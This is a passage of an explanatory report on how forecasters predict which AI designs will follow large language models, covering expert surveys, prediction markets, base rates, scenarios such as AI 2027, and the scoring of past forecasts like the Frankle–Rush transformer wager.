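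If the finding is right, extending a straight line through past index scores will underestimate scores over the next two years. Agents could also test far more candidate networks than people can. Most of those tests would be small, though, so a network that outperforms others only at large scale could still go unnoticed.

### Adoption

AI companies already use agents heavily. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computation.

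This is strong evidence that LLMs that act are useful to the people who build them. It is much weaker evidence for multi-agent systems, because 30,000 agents that each work for a different person don't form a team. To support multi-agent systems, a count of agents would also have to include how often they exchange results.

New network designs are visible mainly in open models, several of which are hybrids. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from Thinking Machines. It is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers, as in latent reasoning. No other open model had both a higher score on Artificial Analysis's index and fewer active parameters. But a small model's efficiency does not show that its design would lead at the largest scale.

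### Hardware and investment

Graphics processors are fast because they do many multiplications at once. During training, a transformer can process every position in a text in parallel, since the whole text is already known. A traditional recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves much of the chip idle. The transformer's speed advantage adds to the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because they counted arithmetic operations rather than training time.

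The AI researcher Sara Hooker called this kind of effect the "hardware lottery" in 2020, meaning that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better in principle. The winning idea then attracts more engineering. For example, the third version of FlashAttention, written for one generation of NVIDIA chips, made attention another 1.5 to 2 times as fast, according to Fichtl and colleagues.

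A new design without well-optimized software can run slower than an established one even if it needs less arithmetic. Suppose a new layer needs half as many operations as attention, but its software uses only 20% of a chip's capacity while attention's uses 60%. The new layer takes 2.5 units of time (0.5/0.2), which is 50% longer than attention's 1.67 (1/0.6).

Designers of alternatives have responded by fitting them to existing chips. S4 can run as a recurrent network to generate output and as a parallel convolution during training. Mamba-2 trades a little flexibility for much more efficient training on modern processors. RWKV's developers wrote custom code for NVIDIA's chips. Most of the alternatives that Fichtl and colleagues compare can now train in parallel, which largely removes the obstacle that held back older recurrent networks.

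Hardware therefore protects the transformer from a rival that is 1.5 or 2 times as efficient in theory, but probably not from one that is 50 or 100 times as efficient. It also favors hybrids over complete replacements, because hybrids can still use the software written for attention. It hardly hinders action models, multi-agent systems or world models like V-JEPA 2, which can all use transformers.

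The billions that companies spend on data centers also favor a broad family of networks, because the money mostly buys processors that can run any network built from large matrix multiplications. Funding for a particular idea, such as the more than $1 billion that AMI Labs raised for world models, reflects what investors expect and pays for the large experiments that could prove them right or wrong.

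### Which evidence matters for which design

For action models in software, the most relevant trends are time horizons and scores on computer tasks such as OSWorld. Both favor general LLMs trained to use tools over separate, specialized models. Neither trend covers robots, for which results in unfamiliar buildings are a better guide.

None of these trends isolates the benefit of a multi-agent system. METR's definition of a long task excludes work that divides easily, Epoch's index ranks individual models, and adoption figures don't measure whether agents cooperate. Experiments that give one agent and a team the same budget remain the best evidence of that benefit.

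Scaling comparisons matter most for predicting which network design will lead, followed by hardware. The most useful new evidence would be a public comparison of full attention, a hybrid and a fixed-memory network, trained on the same data at several scales, up to 10²⁴ training operations or more. If the hybrid or the fixed-memory network improved faster with scale than full attention and could still recall exact details from long texts, there would be a strong case that it will replace full attention.

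## How are long-range forecasts about AI designs made?

Forecasters survey experts, set up prediction markets, count how often designs changed in the past, or write scenarios. Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, and few are about the design that will get it there. In a 2025 survey, most researchers doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI. In early 2026, traders on one prediction market gave a roughly 50% chance that the first AGI would be a transformer. Both results depend heavily on how terms such as AGI are defined.

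### Expert surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 participants, 67% worked in academia and 53% in North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*), so researchers at the companies that train the largest models were a minority.

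The survey question covered all current AI approaches, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the result as a verdict on scaling LLMs. A researcher who thinks transformers only need a way to keep learning would give the same answer as one who expects world models to replace them. The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, because participants could skip topics. Only 31% answered the part on robots and other embodied AI, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected.

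*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about designs more directly. In 2012 and 2013, the survey invited 549 people to pick the research approaches that might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs, and 170 responded. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks (39.6%) and large datasets (35.5%). Swarm intelligence, the option closest to today's multi-agent systems, got 13.6%, and robotics got 4.1%. Some answers depended on who responded. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did.

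In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about the pace, nature and effects of AI progress, including when machines would outperform people. All the researchers had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

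Small changes in wording moved the estimates, sometimes by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was later, at 2116, although machines that can do every task could presumably do every job. In another comparison, participants who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for an event 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away for the same event.

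The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding white paper, covers 339 experts. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how they answered a question about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

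- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median estimate was 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. The 40% is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

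Letting a future panel decide avoids arguing now about borderline cases, but participants must then predict other people's opinions. An earlier question asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the institute then presented the answers as probabilities. But a participant who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "moderate" would answer 60%, even though they give "moderate" a 100% chance of being the most popular choice.

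The panel's experts have also been too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### Prediction markets

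On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays 1 costs 0.44, the price implies a 44% chance. Manifold's play-money market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% on February 23, 2026, down from 51% on February 1. The market is void if nobody has built AGI by 2049, so the price is an estimate for the case in which AGI arrives before then.

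The market has an unusually detailed resolution criterion, the rule that decides the outcome. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence and state-space layers do not. In a hybrid, attention layers must hold more than half of the parameters in the layers that move information between tokens. If the AGI consists of several models, the criterion applies to the one that does most of the reasoning and planning.

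Even this rule doesn't settle whether the 60-layer Qwen3.5 model is a transformer. Three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet. If those layers count as linear attention, the whole model is a transformer. But they are also recurrent, and if they are classified that way, only the remaining quarter of the layers count as transformer layers. In unclear cases, Manifold goes by how the developer describes the model. The leading companies mostly keep their network designs secret, so traders may be betting partly on how a company will describe its future model.

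A "yes" would not necessarily favor LLMs either, because a world model built from transformers, such as V-JEPA 2, would count as a transformer, and so would a team of agents running on a transformer. The market therefore covers only the network, the lowest of the three levels at which a successor can differ from LLMs.

Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* offers four answers. On May 9, 2026 the prices were:

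| Answer | Price |
|---|---|
| Scaling transformers is enough | 7% |
| Transformers remain central, but AGI needs further breakthroughs | 50% |
| Another kind of large foundation model, such as Mamba or diffusion | 5% |
| A paradigm shift, such as JEPA | 38% |

The first two answers add up to 57%, while the other market was at 44% in February. The gap is only weak evidence that opinions changed, because very few people had traded on the second market and its criteria are vague. The categories also overlap, since text diffusion models and JEPAs can both be transformers.

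Another problem with long-range markets is that few people want to lock up money for ten years, as a 2022 comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out. Suppose a trader is sure that the right probability is 50% and buys at 44%. The expected profit is about 14%, but that is only 1.3% a year if the market takes ten years to resolve. Many traders would rather bet on something that resolves next month, so a wrong price can last for years.

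### Base rates

A forecaster can also count how often the leading design has changed and assume it will keep changing at the same rate. People often make this argument without numbers. For example, Computing Community Consortium (2025) reports a speaker's view that the current paradigm is powerful but not final, because AI has kept evolving throughout its history.

In language processing, the leading method has changed three times in about 40 years:

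- **Around 1990:** statistics gathered from large collections of text began to displace rules written by hand.
- **Around 2015:** recurrent neural networks overtook these statistical methods. Google began moving its translation service to such a network in 2016.
- **From 2017 to 2019:** transformers overtook recurrent networks.

Changes in training could count as well. Pretraining on general text followed by fine-tuning became standard from 2018. Training on human ratings turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT in 2022, and large-scale reinforcement learning produced reasoning models in 2024. Including these changes brings the list to six.

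If changes occur independently and at a constant rate, and k of them happened in Y years, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is

P = 1 − e^(−5k/Y)

For three changes in 40 years, this gives 1 − e^(−0.375), or 31%. Other ways of counting give very different answers.

| What counts as a change | Changes and period | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| New leading method for language | 3 in 40 years | 31% |
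| New kind of network with a markedly steeper scaling curve | 1 in 12 years (2012 to 2023) | 34% |
| New leading method or new kind of training | 6 in 40 years | 53% |
| New leading method or new kind of training, since 2012 only | 5 in 14 years | 83% |

The second row uses Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer was the only such change in that period. With only one event, the rate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.46 changes a year, which implies a 1% to 90% chance of another such change within five years.

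The forecast depends as much on what counts as a new design as on how many past changes are counted. If a network with attention in only a quarter of its layers counts, Qwen and Moonshot have already switched, and the remaining question is how many others will follow. The chance of a switch to networks with no attention at all is probably well below the figures in the table, because hybrids can get much of the benefit while keeping some attention for exact recall.

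The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Far more people and computers are used to search for new designs than in 1990, and AI agents have joined the search, which should raise the rate, but chips and software built around transformers should lower it. A reasonable starting estimate is a roughly one in three chance that models at the largest scale will change to a network that is mostly not attention within five years, but a forecaster should readily adjust this in light of scaling experiments.

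### Scenarios and roadmaps

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, often without a probability. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a scenario with many AI services, each built for a limited job. Some would develop new services. Together they could do everything a general intelligence can, without any single agent having to do it all.

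OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, are a roadmap, meaning an ordered list of stages without dates. The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The last level describes AI's ability to do the work of a whole organization. One very capable model could in principle reach it alone, so the level is not a prediction of multi-agent systems, although people sometimes read it that way.

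*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, AI that improves AI, and groups of agents. Developers might organize such a group deliberately, or it might grow out of a market in which agents trade services. Copies of one model can exchange information much faster than people can, so one orchestrator might lead a very large organization without layers of managers. Current systems are far from this, since a few hundred reports can overfill an orchestrator's context. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical LLMs can gain from specialization as human groups do.

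*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to AGI. In its scenario, general intelligence arises from a network of agents that each fall short of it, possibly with people in the network too. AGI might then have no clear moment of arrival and might go unnoticed at first. The paper suggests tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents that communicate heavily form stable clusters.

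These suggestions show how a scenario can be useful in a way that a probability isn't. If AGI could emerge from a network, evaluators need to test groups of models as well as single ones, because testing one model at a time would miss it. Nobody could infer that from a 44% chance that the first AGI is a transformer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by staff, compares this use of scenarios to military planning, in which defense planners prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also recommends choosing in advance observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, that would prompt planners to revise their assumptions.

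Detail makes a scenario useful for planning but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance. Readers can easily forget this, because a detailed scenario feels more convincing than a bare claim.

### Why designs are harder to forecast than capabilities

A forecaster can predict that AI will complete day-long software tasks without knowing how it will do so. But predicting a new design in the same detail would nearly require inventing it. Müller and Bostrom's list of approaches could include neural networks but not the transformer, which was invented four years later. The closest option was a method "currently completely unknown", which 32.5% of respondents chose.

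Genewein and colleagues try to deal with this by separating evolutions of the current paradigm, which large research communities are already working on, from true paradigm shifts, which they call nearly impossible to predict. They count continual learning, layers such as Mamba and better internal world models as evolutions, but explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same design and still disagree on whether it is a paradigm shift.

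Names also change their meaning. "Language model" now covers systems that accept video, and "large action model" has been used for a trained network, a collection of tools, or a gadget's software. A forecast that uses such a name can come true or fail because people started using the name differently.

Finally, new systems can contain old parts, which makes them hard to classify. On Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, someone asked what "at its core" means for a system that has several transformers and other components but no obvious core. In another Manifold market, *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, traders disagreed on whether a program assembled from LLMs is itself an LLM. A robot model with a language model, a video generator and a separate action network would raise the same dispute.

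### Writing a question that can be settled

Consider the claim that action models will replace LLMs by 2030. Nearly every word needs a rule.

| Words in the claim | What is unclear | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Action models" | The leading general LLMs also train on actions | Models that the official OSWorld leaderboard lists as specialized |
| "LLMs" | Most action models are LLMs | Models that the leaderboard lists as general |
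| "Replace" | It could refer to sales, use or performance | The best specialized model scores at least five points higher than the best general one |
| "By 2030" | It could mean the start or the end of the year | On December 31, 2030 |

The question then becomes whether, on December 31, 2030, the best specialized model on the official OSWorld leaderboard will score at least five percentage points higher than the best general model.

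Applying the rule to past dates shows its weaknesses. At the end of April 2026, the specialized model Holo3 had scored 80.4% and the best general model on the board 73.1%, so the answer would have been yes. But the board had no entry for GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% in OpenAI's own test. Including that score would have cut Holo3's lead to 1.7 points, and the answer would have been no. By August, Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Holo3. A better rule would accept scores published by developers and require the lead to last for a year.

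The benchmark may also become too easy. Once a general model scores above 95%, no rival can lead it by five points, so the answer is no even if specialized models are much better at harder work. The question should therefore switch to OSWorld 2.0 or its official successor if that happens. It also needs a rule in case nobody maintains a leaderboard in 2030, and the simplest is to declare the question void.

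A precise question can still fail to test the original claim. Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* used a puzzle benchmark to settle a dispute about scaling and AGI, and one trader objected that a system could reach 60% and be useless at other tasks. Similarly, specialized models could score highest on OSWorld while almost everyone continues to use general ones. Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking several questions about the same claim, such as one about scores, one about each type's share of paid computer-use work, and one about cost per completed task.

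Claims about network designs need different evidence. The AI researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have bet on whether transformers will still lead at the start of 2027. A forecasting question that covered only open models would avoid the secrecy around closed ones: "On December 31, 2030, will at least six of the ten highest-ranked open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index use full or sparse attention in fewer than half of their layers?" The question should specify that sliding windows count as sparse attention and that Gated DeltaNet does not.

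## How are such forecasts tested, and how have earlier ones turned out?

A grader tests a forecast by waiting for its date, applying the resolution criterion and scoring the probability the forecaster gave. Few forecasts about AI designs have been graded this way. People who expected transformers to remain the leading design have been right so far, and several well-known predictions that they will be replaced are not yet due. Forecasts of what AI can do have erred in both directions, but over several years experts have mostly underestimated progress.

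### The Frankle and Rush wager

In 2022, the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether the transformer would still lead on January 1, 2027. Under the terms reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" holds "the state-of-the-art position" on most language benchmarks that day, and Rush wins otherwise.

In an interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*, Rush said he took his side of the bet because of S4, the state-space model that came before Mamba. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core hadn't changed in any important way. But by October 2022 he expected to lose. Companies plan their largest training runs years ahead, so they avoid risky changes, and once chip makers build for the transformer, rival architectures become even harder to try.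 He said the bet was as much about "the sociology of science" as about language processing.

It is unclear whether hybrids such as Qwen3.5 count as "Transformer-like". They do if some attention is enough, but probably not if attention must be the main mechanism. One Manifold user asked about Jamba, another hybrid, and got no clear ruling. A trader reported that Rush said mixtures of experts count as long as the experts are transformers. One could even argue that a state-space layer is a special case of linear attention. Almost any plausible rival would then be Transformer-like, and Rush would have had almost no chance of winning.

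Text diffusion raises the same problem. Rush told Potts he wasn't sure whether a diffusion model made of transformer blocks would count, and that he would have to ask Frankle. One such model, DiffusionGemma, now exists.

Frankle will almost certainly win. With less than four weeks left, the leading open models all still use some attention, and no lab has announced a leading model without it. Rush can still win only if the developer of a top closed model reveals that the model relies mostly on another kind of layer, and the two men agree that it is not Transformer-like.

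### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. For several questions, the grader averages the scores.

Two public forecasts of the wager can be scored. Manifold's play-money market was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Aldred and elifland wrote a version of the question for the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. It was at 72% in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, and 98% in November 2026, with 20.

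| Forecast that a Transformer-like model still leads | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (Metaculus, October 2024) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 56% (Manifold, August 2025) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 64% (Manifold, April 2026) | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 98% (Metaculus, November 2026) | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

The vague wording may explain part of the doubt among Manifold's traders. The Manifold market *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* more strictly required the successor to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. That market stood at 97% in December 2025, although it had only weeks left to run.

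The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score is lowest when the stated probability, f, equals the probability the forecaster believes, p. Someone who believes an event is 64% likely expects a score of 0.23 if they say 64%, and 0.30 if they say 90% to sound confident.

Differences between good forecasters are small on this scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, and superforecasters beat the best LLMs by only 0.017. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, because otherwise a forecaster could score well by answering easy questions.

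In July 2020, Barnett opened a Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, about language modeling in December 2025. The forecast for "yes" was 85% in October 2024 and 94% about a month before the question closed. The leading models with public designs were still transformers or close relatives, so "yes" looks like the right answer, and the two forecasts would score 0.02 and 0.004. Both forecasts were made late, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the result in 2020.

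### A 2021 scenario of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from it quickly. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a grader counted 35 predictions in the entries for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 entirely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged entirely right fell each year, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

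The table adds some of the later claims.

| Year | Original claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "The chip shortage starts to finally let up" | The shortage got worse, and new factories were late |
| 2025 | "AIs can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts." | An AI called Cicero did this in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| 2025 | "What's cool is making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs" | Mostly right about longer running, less so about bureaucracies |
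| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." | Right |

The "bureaucracies" in Kokotajlo's forecast are the part most relevant to multi-agent systems. In his example, a user asks an assistant to buy a USB stick. A small shopping bureaucracy would compare prices and reviews and make the purchase, as part of a larger bureaucracy that receives the user's commands. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explained that he meant arrangements in which one agent calls another and a third reviews the work. Anthropic's research system and Moonshot's Agent Swarm both fit that description.

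However, Kokotajlo also used the word for a single model that writes notes to itself, and he expected that in 2024 this would work less well than people hoped. Reasoning models, which do much the same thing, arrived that year and worked very well. Much of the progress in 2025 came from training single models to reason for longer, and teams of models contributed less. Kokotajlo also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research.

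His scenario also includes a forecast about network design, which has held up well. The leading systems are still transformers in every year, and the changes are in their training and the software around them.

### Brooks and LeCun on the next big thing

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dozens of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. One was the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning", which he predicted would come no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Brooks (2026) repeats those dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

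Brooks considers this prediction correct. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he argues that people accepted LLMs as the next big thing in 2023, and that the key paper, which introduced the transformer, came out in 2017, before he made his prediction. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs. His timing was good, but an LLM is a deep neural network, so it is hard to see how it can lie "beyond deep learning". The prediction has not literally come true, and its deadline is close, but it was right if read as a forecast that something new would dominate the field from about 2023.

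A newer prediction from Brooks is more useful for judging successors to large language models. He expects researchers to try networks that go well beyond today's artificial neurons, but he doesn't expect a clear winner before 2036.

LeCun expects change sooner. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he predicted that within three to five years "nobody in their right mind" would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That puts the deadline between January 2028 and January 2030. Late in 2025 he again said three to five years, this time for world models to become the dominant architecture, which moves the window to between late 2028 and late 2030. If a forecast is restated every year with the same interval, its deadline never arrives, so a grader should hold LeCun to the first dates.

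Almost two years into the first window, LLMs are still at the center of the leading systems. This is only weak evidence against LeCun's forecast, since transformers took only about two years to overtake recurrent networks. Brooks and LeCun could both be right, because world models such as V-JEPA 2 run on ordinary transformers and so could replace LLMs without any new kind of artificial neuron.

### How AI 2027 did in its first year

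AI 2027, another scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, was published in April 2025. It projected that the best score on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, would be 65% in August 2025 and that a publicly available model would reach 80% by April 2026. The first projection was too high, since even the best agentic framework scored only 60.8%. The second was right if the specialized model Holo3 counts, but narrowly wrong if only general models such as GPT-5.5 do. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters because XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark after they made their projections.

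AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's own organization, put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the projected pace. Individual results varied widely:

- On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the projected gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the projected $18 billion.
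- METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success, grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had published, which contained an error.

The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged. They gave each category of prediction equal weight, which produced results between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the graders thought too many of the predictions, 7 of the 15, were about computing power.

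The grade can be used to revise the rest of the scenario. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. But the 65% multiplier from 2025 may already be out of date, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by October 2026.

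The scenario's main forecast about design is still open. It has developers replacing much of the written reasoning with latent reasoning in March 2027.

### Research on long-range accuracy

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that they reveal little about how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. Most also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that a trend will continue, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

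In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders run. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where expertise gave no advantage in the short run.

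The leading network design also changes rarely, which makes forecasts about it look better than they are. Suppose it changes in one year out of twelve. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of change every year is right eleven times and averages a Brier score of 0.083. One who gives the correct chance of 8.3% every year averages 0.076. The scores are almost the same, although the first forecaster was certain that the one important event would not happen.

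Forecasts about what AI can do have a different problem, because AI changes quickly. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity and answered shorter-range questions. The institute checked those shorter-range answers in 2025. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%.

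The largest miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts did better on AI, but neither group was clearly more accurate across all topics. The institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the shorter-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Good short-range forecasters therefore disagree about long-run risk, and their track records can't yet show who is right.

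Forecasters still underestimate progress over much shorter periods. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions for the year. One was that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and it had probably already proved wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May, after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. For 2025, by contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 88% compared with an actual score of 81%.

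### Why track records are hard to read

Too few questions have resolved to show how reliable these forecasters are. To check within ten percentage points that events a forecaster rates at 64% happen 64% of the time, a grader needs about 90 independent questions. Only a handful exist for network designs, and most concern the same event with slightly different wording and dates. If Frankle wins, the 98% forecast will have been more accurate than the 64% forecast, but one result can't show which group forecasts better in general.

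People also remember successful forecasts, and readers know about Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because it did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums it up with "He got it all right" before listing several things he got wrong. If 200 people each made ten predictions by flipping a coin, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got nine or more right. Kokotajlo's predictions were much harder than coin flips, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole result, although he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. A fairer test, which he proposed in 2021, is to compare his scenario with equally detailed ones from the same year.

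Graders can disagree about the same sentence. Kokotajlo wrote of AI models in 2024, "We don't see anything substantially bigger". The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive correct predictions. A year later, Collier counted it as a miss because companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. Leaderboards can also change later. In October 2025, a startup called AGI, Inc. appeared on the official OSWorld leaderboard with 76.3%, far above any general model, but XLANG Lab later removed the entry.

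Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded one-year forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2021, the report predicted that small networks mixing transformer and convolutional layers would match the best image classifier with a tenth of its parameters. It scored this as a hit, although the new network had about a fifth of the parameters and was 1.35 points less accurate. It was stricter about a 2018 forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate without major alternatives, scoring it as a partial hit because, although the answer seemed to be yes, it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

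The report also gives no probabilities for its forecasts, so readers can't tell whether a hit rate of 48% is good. That rate would be excellent if the forecasts were about unlikely events, but poor if they were about nearly certain ones.

### Better tests

Forecasters can learn something in less than ten years if they add intermediate questions. Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* had a deadline at the end of 2025. Its author chose 10²⁶ operations because a training run of that size costs many millions of dollars, so it would show that a leading laboratory was investing heavily in the design. Such a run would be a measurable step towards replacing the transformer, although one trader asked whether hybrids count.

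An intermediate question helps most if the forecaster decides in advance how much the answer will matter. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that hybrids will lead at the largest scale in 2030. They expect a leading laboratory to announce a large hybrid by the end of 2027 with a probability of 80% if hybrids are going to lead, and 30% if not. By Bayes' rule, an announcement should then raise the forecast to

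(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 53%

Without an announcement it should fall to 11%. Writing these numbers down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

Recording the reasons for a forecast also helps, because a forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Before 2025, some of Epoch's forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because laboratories optimize their models for it, and others because scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. When the result was lower than they expected, they could check which assumption had failed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, similarly states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

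The most informative criteria would be based on controlled comparisons instead of leaderboards. Two of the open forecasts in the State of AI Report come close. One is that some agent will fail at new tasks half as often after a month of working for customers, without an upgrade to its model, which would be evidence of learning after release. The other is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and compute. That would be a fair test of AI against people, but a test of multi-agent systems would also need a comparison with a single agent on the same budget.

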